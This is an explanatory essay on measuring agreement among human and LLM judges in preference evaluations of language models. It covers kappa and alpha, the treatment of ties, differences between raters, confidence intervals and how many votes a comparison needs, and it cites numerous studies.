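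With LLM judges, an indirect comparison can get the winner wrong as well as misstate the odds by a multiplier, because the result can depend on the third model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that judges on AlpacaEval sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes the ranking sensitive to the choice of opponent.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, provide a possible example. They tuned Mistral 7B over three rounds and had GPT-4o compare each round's model with two opponents on 805 prompts. The product rule turns their results into two predictions of how often the round 3 model would beat the round 2 model:

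| Opponent | Round 2 win rate | Round 3 win rate | Implied win rate, round 3 against round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 18.5% | 59% (53–66%) |
| GPT-4-0613 | 40.2% | 37.9% | 48% (43–53%) |

The intervals treat the evaluations as independent. A multiplier can't reconcile the two predictions, because it would push both further from 50%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that training on GPT-4o's answers may have made the model more like GPT-4o, which could affect the judge differently when GPT-4o is also the opponent. They haven't tested this, and they trained each model only once. Their results don't include a direct comparison between the two rounds.

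Judging two tuned models against each other takes one judgment per prompt, while judging each against a third model takes two. With three tuned models, both methods take three judgments per prompt, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all the pairs directly.

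## Six raters, 120 answer pairs and the effect of ties on agreement

Six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers and often disagreed. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro collected their votes to test six LLM judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026). Three of the LLM judges generate text by diffusion, refining a whole block at once instead of writing one word after another.

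After dropping one rater, the researchers measured agreement among the other five. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa, for which 0 and 1 have the same meanings, averaged 0.68.

It is partly true that the raters mostly agreed on which answer was better and differed on when to call a tie, but the coefficients make this pattern look stronger than it is because of how they define chance agreement.

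### The sixth rater

Casu and colleagues left out one rater, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the others. These figures appear to be raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters cast the same vote. Over 120 comparisons, the difference amounts to about eight more disagreements with each of the other raters.

Every panel has a rater who agrees least with the others, and dropping that person raises agreement among the rest. Here it raised alpha by only about 0.03. Casu and colleagues don't mention a cutoff set in advance, and low agreement alone can't show whether a rater was careless, used a different threshold for ties or had different tastes. It would be better to exclude a rater for failing a check, for example by voting inconsistently on repeated pairs.

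The exclusion doesn't seem to have changed which judge ranked first. On comparisons where neither the judge nor the rater chose a tie, DiffusionGemma agreed most closely with people whether the researchers used five raters, all six or the majority vote, though the middle of the ranking changed.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement, written *P*<sub>o</sub>, is easy to understand, but two people voting at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>, and divides by the most that could remain:

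$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here *p*<sub>1c</sub> is the share of rater 1's votes in category *c*, such as "A is better", and *p*<sub>2c</sub> is the same share for rater 2.

Fleiss' kappa handles more raters. If *m* people vote on each comparison and *n*<sub>ic</sub> of them choose category *c* on comparison *i*, the agreement on that comparison is the share of pairs of raters who match:

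$$P_i = \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

The average of these values replaces *P*<sub>o</sub>. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared category shares, with everyone's votes pooled.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average distance between two votes on the same comparison, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between two votes drawn at random from all the votes. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. Alpha also works when some raters skip some comparisons.

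Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and rater 2 calls ties much more often:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Rater 1: B | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 35 | 100 |

They cast the same vote 30 + 25 + 10 = 65 times, so raw agreement is 65%. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.33, and

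$$\kappa = \frac{0.65 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.48.$$

Fleiss' kappa pools the votes, which are 42.5% for A, 35% for B and 22.5% ties. Chance agreement rises to 0.354 and the coefficient falls to 0.46. Alpha is also 0.46 if all disagreements count equally. With two raters and complete data, alpha and Cohen's kappa differ when the raters use the categories at different rates, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent.

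### How 71.4% becomes 0.43

Much of the gap between raw agreement and a coefficient is just a change of scale. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with no tie option. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. With two categories used about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so

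$$\frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428.$$

The two figures describe the same votes, although "71% agreement" seems much better than "a kappa of 0.43". Lv and colleagues call their result moderate, following a widely used 1977 scale that applies the term to kappas from 0.41 to 0.60. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

### Is a tie halfway between A and B?

If a tie means that the answers are about equally good, it lies between a vote for A and a vote for B, so two raters disagree less when one votes for A and the other for a tie than when one votes for A and the other for B. Weighted kappa and alpha can both account for this. If a tie means "I can't tell", treating it as a separate category makes more sense. A both-bad vote isn't halfway between A and B either.

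The choice changes the results for the 100 comparisons above:

| A tie against a decisive vote counts as | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full disagreement | 65.0% | 33.0% | 0.48 |
| Half a disagreement | 77.5% | 52.0% | 0.53 |
| A quarter of a disagreement (squared distance) | 83.8% | 61.5% | 0.58 |
| No disagreement | 90.0% | 71.0% | 0.66 |
| Nothing: drop any comparison with a tie | 84.6% | 50.3% | 0.69 |

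The percentages vary more than the coefficients because a lenient rule also raises chance agreement. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports an extreme case. In one test, two LLM judges agreed 30.5% of the time under a strict rule and 86.5% under a lenient rule that counted a tie as matching any vote. Across all the tests, the judges called ties in 32% and 17% of comparisons. Two judges who called ties at those rates and otherwise voted at random would agree about 72% of the time under the lenient rule.

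For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between two human experts and 66% between an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Both figures count a tie against a decisive vote as half an agreement, so the experts may have given the same verdict less than 71% of the time.

Weighted kappa and alpha can handle ordered verdicts, although Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable here because the verdicts have an order. A chance correction would be useful because agreement was highest for the weaker models. Two graders voting at random with GPT-4o's 12.5% rate of wins or ties would reach at least 78% agreement, because both would usually prefer the professional's work.

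### What counts as chance in the six-rater study

Casu and colleagues calculated alpha by labelling each vote with the name of the preferred model, or as a tie. With six models, there were seven possible labels. The raters called ties 23% of the time. If they favoured the models equally often, two votes drawn at random from the whole pool would match about 15% of the time. Raw agreement of 56% then gives an alpha of 0.48, close to the published 0.47.

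But a rater looking at a pair can't vote for the other four models. With three options (the first answer, the second answer or a tie), two random votes would match about 35% of the time, and the coefficient would be about 0.32, which is "fair" instead of "moderate" on the 1977 scale.

The same issue affects the 0.68 for comparisons where both raters picked a side. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown for two raters judging the same pair:

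| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both prefer the same answer | 47% |
| Both call a tie | 9% |
| One calls a tie, the other picks a winner | 28% |
| They prefer opposite answers | 16% |

When neither rater chose a tie, they therefore picked the same answer about 74% of the time (47 out of 63). If chance agreement is one in six, kappa is 0.69, almost exactly the published average. If it is one in two, as it should be for a choice between two answers, kappa is about 0.48.

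This reconstruction assumes that 0.56 is raw agreement, but another published figure supports the reconstruction. Casu and colleagues also compared each rater with the other four using a weighted kappa, which counted a tie as halfway between the two answers. The average kappa was 0.34, close to the 0.36 calculated from the breakdown above.

Ties still lower agreement, since leaving them out raises the coefficient from about 0.32 to 0.48. Even then, the raters chose opposite answers about a quarter of the time. The 63% figure is also less striking given that raters voting at random with 23% ties would produce 54%. Casu and colleagues didn't ask their volunteer raters to explain their ties, so it's unclear how close two answers had to seem for each rater to call a tie.

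### GPT-4 and human raters on MT-Bench

An early and influential comparison of LLM judges with people has a similar gap between results with and without ties. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties. For the first part of each question, the results were:

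| Votes included | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Decisive votes only | 85% | 81% | 50% |

With the random baselines as chance agreement, the coefficient for GPT-4 and a human rises from 0.49 to 0.70 when ties are left out. For two humans it rises from 0.45 to 0.62.

Dropping ties also selects easier comparisons. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. They counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. The 85% therefore excludes comparisons on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, so a study that used a single GPT-4 verdict for every comparison couldn't rely on that figure.

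### Why close systems produce low agreement

On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among human experts. Five experts ranked reports from six AI research tools, three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts judged every set, and each took 45 to 50 minutes on average. The paper also compared the experts' preferences with scores from a benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

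| Systems included | Two experts agree | Expert and benchmark agree |
|---|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The figures in the rows with two systems are rough, since the study had only about 40 comparisons per pair of systems on average. But with the same experts and the same method, the benchmark's agreement with the experts is nearly twice as high for the two most different systems as for the two best. Comparing this benchmark's 51.6% with a figure from another study is therefore not very informative unless the systems in both studies differed by about the same amount.

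Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their comparisons difficult by keeping only the two best reports for each question, because obvious choices would teach their model less. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner would raise their agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit would raise it to only 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. The figure makes sense if they gave full credit, which would mean that 62% of the disagreements involved a tie, almost the same share as in the six-rater study.

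Chance correction can hide raters' agreement that one system is much better than the other. Suppose two raters each prefer the better system 80% of the time, regardless of the question. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. If the analyst labels votes by system, chance agreement is also 68% and kappa is zero. If the analyst labels them "left" and "right", with the order randomised, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. The first kappa measures whether the raters agree on which questions the better system wins. The second also counts their agreement that it is better overall.

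### What agreement says about the winner

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning any vote, whatever the question and whoever the rater. Two raters would then agree only 52% of the time, and the coefficient would be 0.04 if votes are labelled left or right. In 1,000 independent votes, A would win about 600, with an interval for its win rate from 57% to 63%. The votes together would therefore show clearly that A wins more often, even though one rater's vote hardly helps to predict another's.

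Low agreement is a reason to collect more votes and to look for patterns in them. For example, some raters may consistently prefer opposite models, and the overall winner would then depend on who took part.

High agreement doesn't prove that the winner is better, either. Raters who all prefer longer answers will agree with each other even when the longer answer is wrong. James distinguishes reliability, which is whether raters apply a standard consistently, from validity, which is whether they measure what the researchers intended. James also warns that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. And if the raters agree on every comparison, but A wins half of them and B wins the other half, alpha is 1 even though neither model wins overall.

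A study therefore needs an interval for the win rate as well as an agreement coefficient. Researchers could also check raters' attention on factual questions by planting errors in some answers and counting how many raters penalise them.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for judges?

Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between their experts "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the experts' preferences. Their model matched the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time, which they say closes most of the gap. Casu and colleagues also describe disagreement between raters as setting the ceiling on their task.

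But a judge could exceed the 71.4% agreement between experts. Suppose that for every pair of reports, 83% of experts would prefer one and 17% the other. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, as in Lv and colleagues' data. A judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with a single expert 83% of the time. It would agree with Lv and colleagues' labels about 92% of the time, because each label is the majority vote of three experts, and a majority would favour the more popular report more often than a single expert would.

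The limit could also be much lower. If all experts agreed on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts would again agree about 71% of the time, but no judge could match the majority labels more often than that. The best possible score is therefore between 71% and 92%, and the model is 6 to 26 points below it. More votes on each pair would narrow this range.

This also explains how GPT-4 could agree with humans more often than humans agreed with each other on MT-Bench. If two people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always picks the more popular answer could agree with each of them up to 89% of the time. It could do this without having better judgment than they do, just by avoiding their individual quirks.

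A fair test compares the judge and a human against the same target. In the 83-to-17 example, a new expert would match the majority of three others about 78% of the time. A judge that matched that majority 75% of the time would do worse than a new expert, even though 75% is higher than the 71% agreement between experts.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this correction on three software engineering benchmarks, where people had graded code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. They held out each rater in turn and compared that person's grades with the median of the others. Overall, the best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline. Newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

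Some judges still appeared to beat the humans on items that people disagreed about. He and colleagues traced part of this to how they had selected the items. An item counts as disputed because those raters disagreed on it, so their agreement on it is bound to be low, while a judge that played no part in the selection doesn't have this disadvantage. When the researchers put a held-out human in the judge's place on the code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

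Casu and colleagues scored judges and raters in the same way, against individual people, which makes their comparison fairer than most. The best judge, DiffusionGemma, had a weighted kappa of 0.32, within the raters' range of 0.30 to 0.41. It therefore agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other, although with a standard error of 0.04 it could be somewhat better or worse than the average rater.

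On other tasks, LLM judges are far behind people. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people and LLM judges compare replies in 152 social situations, such as a tense conversation between former colleagues. Both groups could prefer either reply, or rate both as good or both as poor. A person matched the experts' label 84% of the time, compared with 43% to 45% for the four LLM judges.

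Some of that gap may come from the two options for not picking a winner. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged single-turn conversations from Arena and chose a tie, including ties between two poor answers, only 4.25% of the time. A judge that almost always picks a winner will usually disagree with people when they choose a tie, even if it shares their preferences on every other comparison.

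## Raters who consistently prefer opposite models

An agreement coefficient can't distinguish raters who vote almost at random from raters with firm but conflicting preferences. If half of a large panel always chose model A and the other half always chose model B, two raters picked at random would agree half the time, as they would if each rater had tossed a coin.

Conflicting tastes seem to explain part of the disagreement in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The study compared short stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by non-reasoning models. Raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. One rater preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs, and another in 37%.

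### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

The researchers took 20 premises, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid instead of a princess, and made three pairs of stories from each. One pair compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. The other two compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, once with GPT-5's reasoning length adjusted automatically and once with its reasoning effort set to high. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. For each pair, they had to choose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then overall, with no option to call a tie.

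Overall, 55.2% of the votes went to the reasoning models. GPT-5 won 60.0% and 62.9% of the votes in its two comparisons, but DeepSeek-R1 won only 42.9%. The individual readers differed much more than this:

| Reader | Chose GPT-5 (own choice of effort) | Chose GPT-5 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 75% |
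| 7 | 90% | 90% |

The highest and lowest rates of choosing the reasoning model differed by 43 points, too much to explain by chance alone. If all seven readers had the same 55% tendency to choose it, those rates would typically differ by about 17 points over 60 pairs.

The readers' tendencies also carried over from one set of stories to the other. The two columns have a correlation of 0.79, although with only seven readers the 95% interval is about 0.09 to 0.97. Random errors on one set would not predict votes on the other. The readers may have been reacting to GPT-5's style, since its sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's.

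The researchers also left out each reader in turn. The reasoning models' share of the votes never moved by more than 4.1 points, and the researchers concluded that no individual drives the results. But that share was only 55.2% with every reader included, and it would have been 51.1% without reader 7.

### Different weights or random error?

To find out why the readers disagreed, the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each one:

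$$P(\text{reader } a \text{ prefers the reasoning model}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_{a,0} + \sum_m \beta_{a,m} x_{a,m})}}$$

Here *x*<sub>a,m</sub> records the story that reader *a* chose on quality *m*, such as empathy, and β<sub>a,m</sub> is the weight of that quality in the reader's overall choice. Readers 1 and 3 relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while readers 4 and 7 gave fairly high weights to many qualities.

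The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa between each reader's overall votes and the same reader's votes on each quality. For six of the seven readers, the quality that best matched their overall votes had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers argue that random voting would not produce this agreement, and that readers probably disagreed because they weighted the qualities differently. Some written comments fit that explanation. On one pair, reader 1 chose the story with "good imagery, dialogue", and reader 7 chose the other because it "builds up characters".

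The kappas rule out readers who answered each question at random, but not a reader who picked a favourite on a whim and then voted for it on nearly every quality. The regressions are also imprecise, since each one estimates six numbers from 60 pairs, and the researchers call the groups of similar readers exploratory.

Differences in how readers weighted the qualities can't fully explain their disagreement either. If readers had agreed about which story was more engaging or more authentic, and differed only in how much each quality mattered to them, alpha would have been clearly higher for the separate qualities than for the overall choice. Alpha was 0.038 for the overall choice and between 0.018 and 0.082 for every quality except empathy, which reached 0.186. Readers 4 and 7 had similar weights, yet in the high-effort comparison one chose GPT-5 30% of the time and the other 90%.

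All seven readers chose the same overall winner in three pairs, and the researchers take this as a sign that readers agree when the difference in quality is clear. Three unanimous pairs are weak evidence for this, because seven readers choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60.

Researchers can test more cleanly whether raters weight a feature differently if they can measure that feature without asking the raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. On a five-point scale, one rater gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji and another gave 0.09, while the number of emojis had no significant effect on the third rater's scores.

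*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) predicted each reader's preferences from measured features of the stories in four datasets. The readers fell into two groups, one mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and other experts. The datasets contain different stories, so part of that split may come from the stories rather than the readers.

### How the choice of panel decides the winner

Suppose that some readers care mainly about plot and others mainly about style. Plot readers choose stories by an invented model, Rowan, over those by its rival, Spruce, 90% of the time. Style readers choose Rowan 10% of the time. A lab hires five readers, and each of them votes on 100 pairs. These are the expected results:

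| Panel | Rowan's share of the votes | Pairs where the majority chose Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 plot readers, 1 style reader | 74% | 95% |
| 3 plot readers, 2 style readers | 58% | 78% |
| 2 plot readers, 3 style readers | 42% | 22% |
| 1 plot reader, 4 style readers | 26% | 5% |

If the two kinds of reader are equally common, a panel hired at random is as likely to favour Spruce as Rowan. A lab that treats its 500 votes as independent would report 58% (interval 54% to 62%) with three plot readers, or 42% (interval 38% to 46%) with two. Both results would be statistically significant, but they would favour different models.

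Taking a majority vote on each pair makes this worse. When three of the five readers are plot readers, Rowan wins 78% of the pairs, which looks like broad support even though the other two readers almost always prefer Spruce. Anyone who receives only the majority labels can't recover the split.

In the story study, an LLM judge preferred DeepSeek-R1 on 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs but matched the human majority on only six. The majority must therefore have chosen R1 on either five or seven pairs (25% or 35%), although R1 won 42.9% of the votes.

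In Sadab and Sakhawat's data, Gemma-3-27B had the highest average rating. Dropping one of the three raters put Claude 3 Haiku first, and dropping another put Mistral Large first and Claude 3 Haiku last.

### Raters as a sample

An interval can account for the choice of raters only if the analysis treats the raters as a sample from a larger group. One way to do this is to resample both raters and pairs, much as Feng and colleagues resampled questions, and keep every vote that a drawn rater cast on a drawn pair. For the panel with three plot readers, resampling only the raters gives an interval from 26% to 90%.

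Keeping each rater's votes together can change the p-value of a comparison. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, drawing whole raters gave a p-value of 0.045. Drawing new raters for each conversation, which ignores each person's habits, gave 0.019.

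The other way is to fit a model with rater effects. For the stories, the researchers used

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reader } a \text{ prefers the reasoning model on pair } i)}{P(\text{reader } a \text{ prefers the other model on pair } i)} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a,$$

where β<sub>0</sub> is the general preference, *u*<sub>i</sub> is how far pair *i* departs from it, and *v*<sub>a</sub> is how far reader *a* does. The model assumes that both departures follow normal distributions and estimates their variances. In 12 of 18 fits, one for each question and pair of models, the variance between readers was larger than the variance between pairs. *Who and What?* (2026), which studies ratings of offensive language, recommends considering such effects even for less subjective tasks.

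GPT-5 won 60.0% of the overall votes when it chose its own reasoning effort. The interval around that figure depends on what the analyst treats as a sample:

| Method | 95% interval | What it generalises to |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 140 votes as independent | 51.9–68.1% | More votes, if readers and pairs made no difference |
| Resample pairs | Entirely above 50% | New stories, same seven readers |
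| Use each reader's rate as one observation | 41.7–78.3% | New readers like these, same stories |
| Model with reader and pair effects | 43.4–77.5% | New readers and new stories of the same kind |

When only the pairs were resampled, GPT-5 was ahead in 99.9% of the resamples. When the readers are also treated as a sample, the votes are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is better overall. Some results still hold, such as its lead on empathy, where it won 68.6% of the votes, with an interval from 56.2% to 84.1%. Even these results apply only to new readers like these seven, who all studied English or psychology at one university.

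More pairs can't make up for too few raters. In a design where everyone rates everything, the part of the variance of a model's average score that affects comparisons between models is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater} \times \text{model}}}{n_{\text{raters}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{model}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_{\text{raters}}\, n_{\text{items}}}.$$

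The first term measures how much raters differ in which models they favour, and only hiring more raters reduces it. In the emoji study, Sadab and Sakhawat found 19 of the 28 differences between models significant when they treated the three raters as fixed, but none when they treated the raters as a sample. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters. That is probably too few, because their calculation appears to treat the whole observed spread between models as real, although disagreement among the three raters could have produced all of it.

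With just seven raters, resampling is unreliable because it can only reuse the preferences of those already on the panel, and its intervals tend to be too narrow. An interval based on the t distribution, like the one in the third row of the table, is safer.

### Why raters disagree about ordinary chatbot answers

Stories are an unusually subjective case, but people also disagree about everyday requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets of human preferences. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

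The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
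| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or made-up facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to causes such as underspecified requests and response style, and conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors. For example, one person asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and a reasonable reader could prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

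But the researchers inferred these reasons from the answers; the raters didn't state them. The researchers also labelled only pairs that raters disagreed on. Many pairs that raters agree on probably differ in length or format too, so the percentages would be stronger evidence if the researchers had labelled those pairs in the same way.

### What LLM judges do when people are divided

An LLM judge could call a tie when people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that used the Arena-Hard prompt. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs where raters were divided and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

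This matters more because the judge favoured some kinds of answer over others on divided pairs. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On underspecified requests, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while answers that asked for clarification scored 6.94. A developer who trains a model to refuse or ask for clarification whenever users might reasonably object to an answer would therefore lower the model's win rate, even if many people approved of the policy.

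Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark that uses real users' prompts and an LLM judge. Of the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured the complying answer every time. They suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalising refusals, but it would also remove much of the evidence for comparing two alignment methods that differ mainly in when they refuse. Reporting the divisive prompts separately would preserve that evidence.

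Judges also match people less well on divided items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, present UPHELD, a set of conversations by professional writers. Five raters compared a model's next turn with the writer's own, scoring how similar the content and style were and whether the model's turn was reasonable. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about 25% of the items. The table shows agreement with the most common human score:

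| Raters who gave that score | Human raters | LLM judge, 1–5 scale | LLM judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Subasic and colleagues treat disagreement between people as a measure of how difficult an item is. But some of the pattern would appear whatever the judge did, because a score that only two of five people chose is a poor target. On the 1–5 scale, the judge falls further behind the human raters as agreement rises, from 0.13 below them to 0.37 below. This comparison overstates how well the humans did, because each rater's own score helped decide which score was most common. Holding out one rater at a time, as He and colleagues did, would show whether divided items are especially hard for judges.

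### When to average disagreement and when to report it

Averaging works best when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), raters scored code and its output against a fixed rubric, and the estimated variance between raters was only 0.0014, so averaging their scores loses very little information.

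Averaging raters' preferences can also be right when their tastes differ. A company that has to give all its users the same model may reasonably want the one that wins the most votes. Its raters then need to resemble its users, and its confidence interval has to account for the choice of raters.

Reporting disagreement matters most when different groups would choose different models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked models separately by voters' age and country. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, so a developer whose users are mostly young could pick the wrong model by relying on the overall ranking.

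Some disagreements between raters are about facts, and someone has to check those facts to settle them. When one rater notices a false claim in an answer and three others miss it, the average favours the wrong answer, and reporting a three-to-one split treats a factual question as a matter of taste.

Researchers can often tell whether raters disagree because of taste or carelessness by showing them some of the same pairs twice. The disagreement is mostly noise if raters contradict their own earlier votes about as often as they contradict each other, whereas raters who repeat their own votes but keep disagreeing with each other have different standards. The seven readers' votes show that some of them leaned towards different models, but because no reader saw the same story twice, the votes don't show how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

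## How many votes and which prompts: Chatbot Arena against MT-Bench

When a study shows a pair to a second rater, or to the same rater twice, it uses a vote that could have gone to a new prompt. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough*, Wilson Lee works out how many votes a comparison needs and whether a better choice of prompts can reduce that number. Lee concludes that differences between models are easier to detect with MT-Bench's 80 fixed questions than in Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like. The evidence for that advantage is weak, though Lee's rule for the number of votes is sound.

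### The number of votes a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80% or 90%.

Suppose a model's true share of the decisive votes is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. With *n* independent decisive votes and a small margin, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. The result is significant at the 5% level if the observed share is more than 1.960 standard errors from 50%. In 90% of studies, the observed share will be no more than 1.282 standard errors below the true one. The study therefore has 90% power when the true margin equals 1.960 + 1.282 standard errors:

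$$\delta = 3.242 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{3.242^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

| True share of decisive votes | Lead in Elo points | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 6,600 |
| 54.1% (A in the running example) | 28 | 1,600 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
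| 65% | 108 | 117 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges favour their own medical answers, independently arrives at about 114 observations for a win rate of 65%.

In the running example, A won 54.1% of 740 decisive votes. If that is its true share, a study needs about 1,600 decisive votes to detect the difference reliably, or 2,160 votes in total when 26% are ties. With 740 decisive votes, the power is about 60%, so about four in ten repetitions of the study would find no significant difference.

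The rule depends on the margin, which nobody knows in advance. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and gives an example in which a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the study would need fewer than 70 votes, and if it were 51%, it would need 26,300. A small pilot can reveal a very large lead but can't distinguish a small lead from none. It is safer to decide how large a lead would matter in practice and calculate the votes needed to detect it.

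Researchers can also simulate a study before running it. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated pairwise votes on 24 transcription systems, with 30 votes per participant, and checked how often the votes recovered the right ranking. In the simulation, a 90% chance of recovering it required at least 80 participants, and the study recruited 106.

### What small studies do to the results they report

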